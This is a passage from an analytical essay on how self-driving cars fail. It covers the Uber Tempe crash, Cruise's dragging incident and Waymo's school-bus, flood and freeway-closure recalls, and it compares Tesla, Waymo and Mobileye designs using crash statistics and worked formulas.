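| Wrong predicate | The rule is sound, but the system classifies the flashing lights as off | Improve the perception |
| Lost memory | The system detects the lights, a lorry briefly hides them, and the car sets off | Store the earlier detection |

"Rule" is used loosely here, because much of the software in these cars is learned, and a trained network can also lack a response to a situation or rank two aims wrongly. The types of failure therefore describe what a car did, and only sometimes what its code contained. One crash can involve several types.

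### Uber in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

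Uber's software labelled each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with that label. For instance, a vehicle in a lane would normally continue along it. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded before the change.

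The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away. Every row below describes the same person walking across the road.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane and stationary, alternating |
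| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At a typical walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the pedestrian would move 5.6 metres sideways in four seconds, more than the width of a lane, but only 14 centimetres in the tenth of a second between the two "bicycle" rows. A program that keeps four seconds of positions can fit a line through them and find that she is crossing. If it discards all but the last tenth of a second, it must rely mostly on the label, and bicycles usually travel along the lane.

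The NTSB gives three reasons for the wrong predictions, each a different type of failure. The system misclassified the woman, never labelling her a pedestrian. It discarded its record of her movement each time it changed her label. It also lacked a rule for people crossing illegally, as its design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The software in the Tempe crash did not assign pedestrians a goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, as long as it kept detecting the person and labelling them a pedestrian. Adding the goal alone would not have helped in Tempe, because the software labelled the pedestrian a vehicle, so a rule about pedestrians would not have applied.

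Another part of the design took effect in the last 1.2 seconds. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing, so when avoiding a collision needed hard braking, the software waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. No alert sounded when this pause began. After it, the car would brake hard only if that would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently. The design relied on the operator to resolve the conflict between two sensible aims, avoiding people and avoiding needless emergency stops.

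How much did the pause cost? If a car travelling at speed *v* brakes at a constant rate *a* over a distance *d*, it hits whatever is there at

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2ad}$$

When the software predicted the collision, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Immediate braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to under 20 mph. But the software also capped the build-up of braking at 5 m/s³, so braking needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. The car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. Removing the pause alone would therefore have achieved little, because the software had already lost more than four seconds to wrong predictions.

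Uber later made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and added crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks. It also removed the pause before braking, raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase to 20 m/s³, and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the new software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Because the simulation tested several changes at once, it doesn't show which mattered most.

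A much simpler system might have been enough. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, in effect a runtime monitor that could act on its own, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between their commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

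The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds and had been distracted by her phone throughout the trip. Investigators also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures. They found that its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, that operators regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks, and that operator training included practice with such pedestrians. The case therefore differs from McCarthy's qualification problem, which concerns exceptions that nobody has thought of. Uber had thought of this exception and taught it to its staff, but had not put it into the software's list of goals.

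### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit the woman and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise explained the second movement in a recall it filed that November with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The software had misclassified the impact as a collision from the side, so it moved the car out of traffic. The rule was also incomplete. Clearing the lane after a scrape with another car is reasonable only if nobody is under the wheels, a condition that a human driver would hardly think to state.

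In this case, the wrong label triggered the car's fallback, which was to pull over. A car that stayed still after any unexplained contact would avoid this error, but it would sometimes block a road after a minor bump.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a driverless taxi illegally passing a stopped school bus, according to The Robot Report. The taxi belonged to Waymo, part of Google's parent company, Alphabet. NHTSA said the car had come out of a side street on the bus's right and passed the bus while its red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October, titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

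Waymo described the fault that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). (The manufacturer writes the text of such a report, and the regulator publishes it.) The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus might then calculate that it was in the bus's way, or in the way of another priority vehicle, and drive on while the lights were still flashing. For a bus *b*, the two requirements are

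$$\text{active signals}(b) \Rightarrow \text{stay}, \qquad \text{impeding}(b) \Rightarrow \text{move}$$

The rules to get out of a priority vehicle's way and to stay still for a school bus each make sense alone, but they conflict when the software applies both to the same bus. The software was also usually wrong to conclude that the car was impeding the bus, since a bus that is loading children is not trying to move. Waymo could have fixed either fault. It fixed the conflict by changing the software so that getting out of a priority vehicle's way no longer outranked staying still for a school bus.

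The feature for priority vehicles had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, which began with a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do, and the new predictions led cars to calculate that they were impeding a bus when they were not. Before the release, the ranking of the two requirements had seldom mattered, so the older software could easily have passed a test. McKeown and Harvey described unforeseen interactions of this kind among SPAM's hand-written rules in 1987. In Waymo's case, a change in the predictions exposed the conflict, and the rules about buses may not have changed.

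The first known case occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued past the bus. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that such events had become more frequent. By 17 November, every car had the new software. Waymo reported 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

"Rules in conflict" is the best description of this failure, but a programmer may not have written the faulty ranking. Waymo left the recall form's space for the cause of the defect blank and identified the component only as its fifth-generation software. It wrote that the system "reasoned that it should proceed", which could describe a line of code or the output of a trained network. The case is therefore good evidence that two aims can conflict, but only weak evidence about hand-written rules in particular.

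### A wrong answer from a person

On 12 January 2026, two months after the update, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

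In this case the rule was correct, and the car had already acted correctly when a person gave it the wrong information about whether the rule's condition was met. The NTSB has not explained the person's error, and its investigation continues.

The question combines two conditions, so "no" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. Asking about each condition separately would have shown which one the agent disputed, and the software could have compared each answer with its own detections.

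The weight that a system gives to the answer matters too. Suppose the car's own estimate is a 90% chance that the bus has active signals, and that agents answer correctly 95% of the time whichever way the truth lies. If the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the car's, the chance that the signals are active after a "No" is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

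Even after a reliable agent's answer, there would still be a one-in-three chance that children were boarding. Passing could kill someone and waiting takes only a few seconds, so the car should stay where it is and ask again. If the car's own estimate were only 50%, the same answer would reduce the chance to 5%. The NTSB account doesn't give Waymo's estimate or its method of combining that estimate with the agent's answer, so these figures only illustrate how a fallback to human judgement can still go wrong.

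Human drivers also wrongly passed the bus that morning. Three passed it after the Waymo car had stopped, a fourth passed before the agent replied, and a fifth followed the Waymo car. An agent watching the scene would have seen several cars drive past without stopping, but nobody has established whether this influenced the agent's answer.

### Violations after the fix

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a query into whether the 2025 update had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. Schools had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In a letter quoted by GovTech, the Austin district complained that one car drove past a bus while a pupil was still in the road. Waymo responded that it had made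 significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

"Most incidents came after the fix" sounds like proof that the fix failed, but the two periods differ greatly in length. The faulty software was in wide use from mid-September to mid-November 2025, or about two months. The period from then until the query lasted almost a year, of which about nine months were in term time. If violations had continued at the same monthly rate, about 82% would have come after the fix:

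$$\frac{9}{9 + 2} \approx 0.82$$

Even if the update had cut the monthly rate of violations by up to 78%, more than half of them would still have come after it. The regulator's statement is therefore consistent with an update that prevented most violations, but not with one that removed every cause. The January case shows at least one cause that a change of priorities could not have removed.

The lack of citations since March is encouraging, but Waymo's cars could have committed violations that were never cited. A police officer or camera operator has to issue a citation, and by Waymo's account the first case, in September 2025, led to none. The months since March also include the summer holidays. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the regulator also wants to identify what caused the later incidents, which would show whether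 the old conflict remained or new faults produced the same behaviour.

None of these counts gives a failure rate, because nobody has published how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered. Twelve citations would be a rate of 1.2% in 1,000 encounters but 0.012% in 100,000. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the recall report omits the figures.

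### Flooded roads

A driverless car can detect a hazard and still respond too weakly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

The most natural explanation is a missing rule. On faster roads, the software responded to possible floodwater but didn't reliably stop the car. A conflict between rules is also possible, because a car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind, and the defect concerned only higher-speed roads. Waymo doesn't say which explanation is right. It is also hard to tell how deep the water is, because a camera or lidar measures its surface and not the road beneath it. A car that stopped for every wet patch that might be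 deep would block traffic on many rainy days.

Waymo first restricted the operational design domain. On the day of the incident, it began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA acknowledged this as an interim remedy while Waymo developed a final one. Such a restriction can be quick and effective, but it depends on predicting where flooding will occur.

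### Closed freeway lanes

Restrictions were also the first response when Waymo's cars drove into construction zones, and in this case the problem recurred twice. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the events up to June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describe those from October onwards.

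| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how its cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software; freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
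| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| Mid-November | California bars Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stops freeway driving nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall without a finished remedy |

By Waymo's account, the April failures were wrong predicates, because the cars did not recognise the signs that closed the ramps. Waymo was less precise about May, saying that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a conflict between rules, and the second another wrong predicate. Waymo did not separate the two in its filing, although it owns the cars and their data.

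The June update addressed both possibilities. It improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they might already be in one. Waymo also improved its methods for identifying planned roadworks in advance.

"Don't drive in a closed lane" is a short rule with few exceptions, but "closed" is hard to define. Road crews close lanes with signs, cones, barrels, lit arrows and parked lorries, often in combinations that change during the night. A list of planned closures helps unless a crew starts early or works on a different lane. A car that recognises ramp signs in Phoenix may still misread a line of cones in California.

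Ranking the hazards is also difficult. A car should normally stay out of a closed lane even if its own lane is slow, but if a lorry ahead sheds its load, an empty closed lane may be the safest place to go. If construction zones ranked above all other hazards, the car would behave correctly in the first case but not in the second, so the right order depends on how serious each danger is at that moment. The same applies to school buses when an ambulance is waiting behind the car.

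The incidents came in clusters, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake wherever they meet the same conditions, much as retrained image classifiers share many of their errors. The thirteen incidents in the spring were therefore perhaps two or three independent failures. It is also unclear from the spring and autumn totals whether the June update reduced the problem, because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars handled correctly in either period.

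Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents. By the calculation used earlier for benchmark runs without a failure, eleven harmless incidents are still consistent with a collision chance of up to 24% per incident, and the evidence is even weaker because the incidents were clustered. Rivers reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles, without waiting for a crash, called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working.

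A separate incident, a day after the three on 9 November, involved no cones. Police were running a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic and create a gap ahead. According to Rivers, a Waymo car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, also lists it among the incidents behind the California ban. Neither Rivers nor Hogan says what the software detected. The system could fail even if its detector labelled every patrol car correctly, because recognising that the road is closed depends on context, namely how the cars are moving together, which no single box shows. Overtaking slow vehicles is usually good driving, so a planner without a rule or training examples for roadblocks is likely to try it.

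The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be Waymo's whole fleet. Its interim remedy is to keep them all off freeways. This will prevent further incursions while it lasts, but Waymo can find out whether the underlying fault is gone only by running tests or by driving near closures again.

### An officer who disappears from view

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November over how its cars respond when police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

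The software most likely did not retain the officer's signal. A detector reports only what is visible in the current image, so it draws no box around an officer hidden behind a van. A rule such as "stop while an officer signals stop" therefore stops applying when a van blocks the view, although the officer's instruction still stands. In Tempe, the software dropped a person's history because her label changed. Here an obstruction seems to have had a similar effect, though Waymo has not published the mechanism.

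The usual repair is to store the instruction until something cancels it. Let *sₜ* mean that the system detects a stop signal at moment *t*, and *rₜ* that it detects a release, such as a wave forward. The car should hold, written *hₜ*, if

$$h_t = s_t \ \text{ or } \ (h_{t-1} \text{ and not } r_t)$$

If the officer raises a hand at second 1 and a van hides him from second 3 to second 5, a rule without memory releases the car at second 3. With the formula above, *h* stays true throughout because the system has detected no release.

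Memory makes false detections more costly, however. Suppose a system checks ten images a second and mistakes a bystander's gesture for a stop signal in one image out of 1,000. Without memory, the mistake lasts a tenth of a second and hardly matters. With memory, a single mistake holds the car until a release arrives, and the bystander will never give one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 seconds is

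$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 26\%$$

Engineers can reduce this by requiring the signal to last for several images before storing it. They also need a way to end a stored instruction when the officer who gave it has gone from view. The officer might wave the car on while still hidden, or walk back to the kerb and let the traffic lights take over. A time limit would eventually release the car, but if it is too short, the car will move off while the officer, hidden behind the van, is still holding traffic.

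Waymo finished updating its software for this fault on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

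## What developers replaced, what they kept, and how their fleets perform

Tesla and Waymo both once ran their cars on many separate modules and have since replaced most of them with large trained networks. They disagree about what has to stay explicit, and each earns money from the design it recommends. It is hard to tell from their crash records who is right, because the records cover whole cars.

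### Tesla's case against written logic

Tesla's cars run on one end-to-end network that turns camera video into the next steering and acceleration commands. Tesla previously used a modular system, with separate programs for perception and planning. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), explained why the company gave up that system even though it was much easier to debug.

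His main reason is that "codifying human values is really difficult". For example, a car approaching an obstacle at 15 metres per second (34 mph) can stop in 28 metres by braking at 4 m/s², or in 56 metres by braking half as hard. Both avoid the obstacle, so a rule against hitting things doesn't determine which is better. Passengers dislike both late, hard braking and needlessly slow driving, and the best compromise changes with speed and situation.

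In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) also argues that information gets lost between modules. In one of his clips, a Tesla waits for the last of several chickens to cross the road. In another, geese are standing still, and the car backs up and drives around them. A box labelled "bird" doesn't record how the bird's legs are moving, so a planner that receives only boxes would have to treat a chicken about to cross and a resting goose alike. Any rule over names and boxes has the same limit. A single network can use the leg movement without anyone building what he calls a "chicken leg detector". Its timing is also predictable, whereas branching code can take longer in some scenes than in others.

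### The puddle and the empty lane

His best-known example is a large puddle on the car's side of a two-way road. A programmer has already written "stay out of the oncoming lane" and now adds "avoid puddles", so the two rules conflict. Adding "unless the oncoming lane is empty" isn't enough, because a bend or a hill may hide traffic in a lane that looks empty. In the clip, the view is clear and the car drives around the puddle.

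The choice can be written as a comparison. Let *c* be the cost of driving through the puddle, *L* the cost of a head-on collision, and *q* the chance that going around leads to one. The car should go around if

$$q\,L < c$$

If a collision is 100,000 times as bad as the puddle, the car should go around only when *q* is below one in 100,000. On a long straight road, *q* might be one in a million. Just before a blind bend, it might be one in a thousand, so the car should drive through the water. A detector could output one puddle and no oncoming cars in both places.

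The comparison takes one line of code, but its quantities are hard to estimate. The cost *c* depends on the depth of the water, the car's speed and whether a cyclist would get soaked, while *q* depends on how far the cameras can see and how fast people drive there. But a developer could train networks to estimate *c* and *q* and still keep the comparison explicit, so that an engineer could read *L* and change it. The example is therefore a strong argument against fixed priorities and hand-written estimates, but a weaker one against using any explicit structure.

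An end-to-end network instead learns a trade-off from recorded driving. In a post quoted by Teslarati, Elluswamy says that training on human data gives the cars values aligned with human ones. But human drivers also pass stopped school buses, as several did in Austin in January 2026, so someone must still decide which drivers the network should copy.

Engineers make that decision when they select the data. Elluswamy estimates that Tesla's customers produce about 500 years of driving a day, most of it too dull to be useful. Tesla collects the interesting parts with triggers, some of them small networks that detect particular scenes, such as a school bus or a fire engine crossing. A list of triggers covers only what someone thought to look for, but Tesla can also flag moments when the driver did something the model had not predicted, which can turn up cases that nobody listed.

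He says the network has to reduce thirty seconds of input, roughly two billion tokens (small units of data), to two numbers without learning spurious correlations, which is the problem of shortcuts on a very large scale. He considers evaluation the hardest part, because a model can match recorded drivers well and still drive badly, and because building a balanced set of test scenes is tedious. Tesla can have the same network output objects, traffic lights or an explanation in words, which engineers use for debugging. These outputs don't control the car, so a correct description of a red light doesn't guarantee that the car will stop.

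### Waymo's mixed design

Waymo accepts much of this. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* dismisses the industry's early collections of small modules as "modular spaghetti" and prefers to let data, rather than "brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

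The company described its replacement in December 2025, in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. The system has three trained parts and a check:

- A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs explicit objects with their attributes, and also *embeddings*, lists of numbers whose meaning the model learns during training.
- A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, handles rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.
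- A decoder uses both to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car.
- A separate validation layer then checks each path.

Waymo uses the embeddings to address the problem of lost information. An embedding can carry the movement of a chicken's legs to the planner even though no programmer created a field for it. Training uses errors in the final path to adjust all three parts. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov therefore says that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that a system trained this way can still have modules.

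Waymo keeps the explicit objects and road elements because they make checking and simulation easier. If a recorded scene has ten pedestrians, an engineer can test whether the encoder found all ten. In Waymo's experience, the vision-language model is not enough on its own because it is too slow for real-time control and its spatial reasoning is poor.

The validation layer tests proposed paths against physical limits and traffic laws, and it can block a path that breaks one. It resembles a runtime monitor, but Waymo calls it "AI-based" and doesn't list the checks in its posts or say how many of them people wrote by hand. Enforcing a traffic law such as "don't pass a school bus with active signals" also requires detecting the signals, and if the layer relies on the same perception as the planner, one error can make both fail. For example, if half of all dangerous paths came from shared errors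 that the layer missed, catching 90% of the rest would block only 45% of the total.

Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, makes the strongest claim against Tesla's approach in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He says Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and found them "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". He gives no figure for the bar or for how far the systems fell short. In published research on one such prototype, EMMA, Waymo reported that its spatial reasoning was poor and that it needed too much computing power. These accounts are reasonable evidence about Waymo's own attempts but weak evidence about what Tesla or anyone else can build.

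Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with 15 years of testing. Tesla has the opposite interest, since its cars have no lidar and investors like the promise of a simpler system that can spread quickly. According to Understanding AI, both sides probably exaggerate their differences. Wayve, a British company that also promotes a single network, includes a "safety expert sub-system" in its own diagram.

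### Mobileye's explicit limits

Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems to carmakers, also combines learned perception with explicit limits on what the car may do. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, dates from 2017 and defines safe driving by formulas. For one car following another, it assumes the worst: the front car brakes as hard as it can (*b*max), while the rear car accelerates at *a* for a response time *ρ* and only then brakes, at no less than *b*min. With rear speed *v*ᵣ and front speed *v*f, the smallest safe gap is

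$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b*min is 4 m/s² and *b*max is 8 m/s². The gap must be at least 40 metres. If the developer assumes that the front car can brake at only 6 m/s², the answer falls to 32 metres.

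As in the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, one formula covers every kind of vehicle ahead. But people have to choose the braking values, and a cautious choice leaves a gap that other drivers will keep pulling into. Tesla's complaint about codifying values applies here too, although a regulator could at least see the values and dispute them. The guarantee also depends on perception, because a correct formula produces the wrong gap if the distance is wrong.

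All three companies use learned perception, and Tesla and Waymo also use learned planning. None of them defends a car that runs mainly on rules applied to labelled boxes. The remaining dispute is whether explicit objects and checks should stay in the car once the networks are good, or serve only for training and debugging.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its mileage, so others can calculate its crash rate. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and compares them with police records for human drivers in the same areas. It excludes freeways from the human figures and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them go unreported to police.

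On this method, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, whoever was at fault:

$$1 - \frac{0.67}{3.77} \approx 82\%$$

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%. The reduction in crashes with serious injuries is larger, at 95%, but it is based on three Waymo crashes, where the human rate would predict about 58. Because that count is so low, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

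Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, with results at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. In a separate study, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of the gap.

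The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defended Waymo's figures but fairly complained about the shortage of outside analysis. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) supplied an outside analysis that July in *Rise of the machines*, written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. A deployed airbag always counted as reportable, while a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually didn't. At least two of the three had to agree, or all three settled the case by discussion.

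They judged that 22% of the crashes were or might be reportable. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The study is still a preprint and relies on judging which crashes were reportable, but that judgement would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. If the true count were 50% higher, the rate would still be 53% below that of human drivers, and it would take about 200 crashes to match their rate.

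The results vary by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because it covers only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag, over which the average human rate would produce two crashes. For San Francisco, Waymo reports a larger reduction than IIHS does, with 90% fewer injury crashes. The two comparisons cover different years and kinds of crash. Teoh and colleagues also used a human rate for the whole urban area, without Waymo's adjustment for district, so the choice of benchmark may account for part of the difference.

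### What can distort the comparison

Driverless cars are often empty, so their crashes have fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a single-author preprint covering several companies, finds that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside. Among the more severe crashes, somebody was hurt in 28% of those involving a driverless car, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. That part of the reduction in injuries is a real benefit, but it comes from empty seats instead of better driving. Waymo's count of crashes with an airbag deployment, also 82% lower, should depend much less on who is inside.

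Another weakness is that the companies write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Teoh and colleagues also used these descriptions, to judge severity as well as who hit whom.

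The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car that beats it isn't necessarily better than an attentive person. Waymo acknowledges this and says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a separate rate for sober drivers. Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. In the newsletter Changing Lanes, Miller quotes the group Impact NYC's claim that Waymo's cars have more serious or fatal crashes than New York's for-hire fleet, and says the claim is wrong. Any such comparison has to account for differences between New York's streets and those of the cities where Waymo has driven most of its miles.

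None of these problems is large enough to account for a reduction of two-thirds or more. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on the city streets they use. That evidence doesn't cover freeways, where the cars repeatedly entered closed lanes, or snow, which is rare in the cities Waymo serves.

### The data available for Tesla

Most of Tesla's figures are for cars with a driver who must supervise the software. Elluswamy says these cars go at least twice as far between collisions as manually driven Teslas, both on and off highways, over billions of miles. These figures measure the combined performance of the driver and the network, and the driver can take over when a situation becomes difficult.

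Drivers also choose when to switch the software on, which can create a difference by itself. Suppose that easy miles produce one crash per million and hard miles five, whoever is driving. If 80% of supervised miles are easy but only 40% of manual miles are, the two rates are

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 5 = 1.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 5 = 3.4$$

The software would appear almost twice as safe even if it made no difference to safety. Separating highways from other roads removes some of this effect, but drivers can still choose when to use the software based on weather, traffic or how well they know the route.

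Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of results for European regulators, reports over 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six cities, with no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99%. If the tests were independent, that result would be consistent with a rate of up to one safety-critical event in about 77,000 tests. But repeated drives over the same routes aren't independent, and they are poorly suited to finding situations that nobody expected.

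Since early 2026 Tesla has also carried passengers in Austin without a supervisor in the car. Comparing its crash rate on those trips directly with Waymo's would require Tesla's mileage, but IIHS reports that Waymo is the only company to volunteer its driverless mileage. As a result, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), the industry has no standard measure for its safety claims.

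### Why fleet figures can't isolate the rule layer

Even with perfect mileage data, comparing Waymo with Tesla would not show whether explicit checks help. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, and Tesla's don't. The companies also differ in training data, remote assistance and choice of streets. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's and Cruise's driverless fleets in San Francisco and found Waymo's crash rate below the human benchmark and Cruise's well above it. Any of several differences between the companies could explain that result.

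A direct test would switch off the validation layer in half of one company's cars. Suppose the layer prevents a fifth of injury crashes. Cars with it would have 0.67 per million miles and cars without it about 0.84. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates *r*₁ and *r*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group must drive roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(r_1 + r_2)}{(r_1 - r_2)^2} \approx 420 \text{ million miles}$$

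The two groups together would need about three times the distance that Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. If the layer prevented half of all injury crashes, its effect would be detectable after about 35 million miles per group, but a company that believed its layer worked that well could hardly justify removing it. Waymo could more reasonably publish how many paths the layer rejects and what happens when a car follows those paths in simulation. The results would depend on the quality of the simulator, but they would at least be about the layer itself.

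Crash rates also leave out much of what traffic rules are for. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count, so a fleet can have a very low crash rate and still regularly break an important rule.

### Offside in football

Rules over learned tracking already work well in a closed setting, as in the semi-automated offside system that FIFA used at the 2022 men's World Cup. Twelve cameras under the stadium roof tracked the ball and up to 29 points on each player's body, 50 times a second. Trained models found the points, and hand-written geometry used them to check for offside.

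Measure every distance from the defending team's goal line. Let *a* be the distance of the attacker's nearest point, not counting hands and arms, *b* that of the ball, *d*₂ that of the second-nearest defender and *h* that of the halfway line. At the moment a teammate plays the ball, the attacker is in an offside position if

$$a < \min(b,\ d_2,\ h)$$

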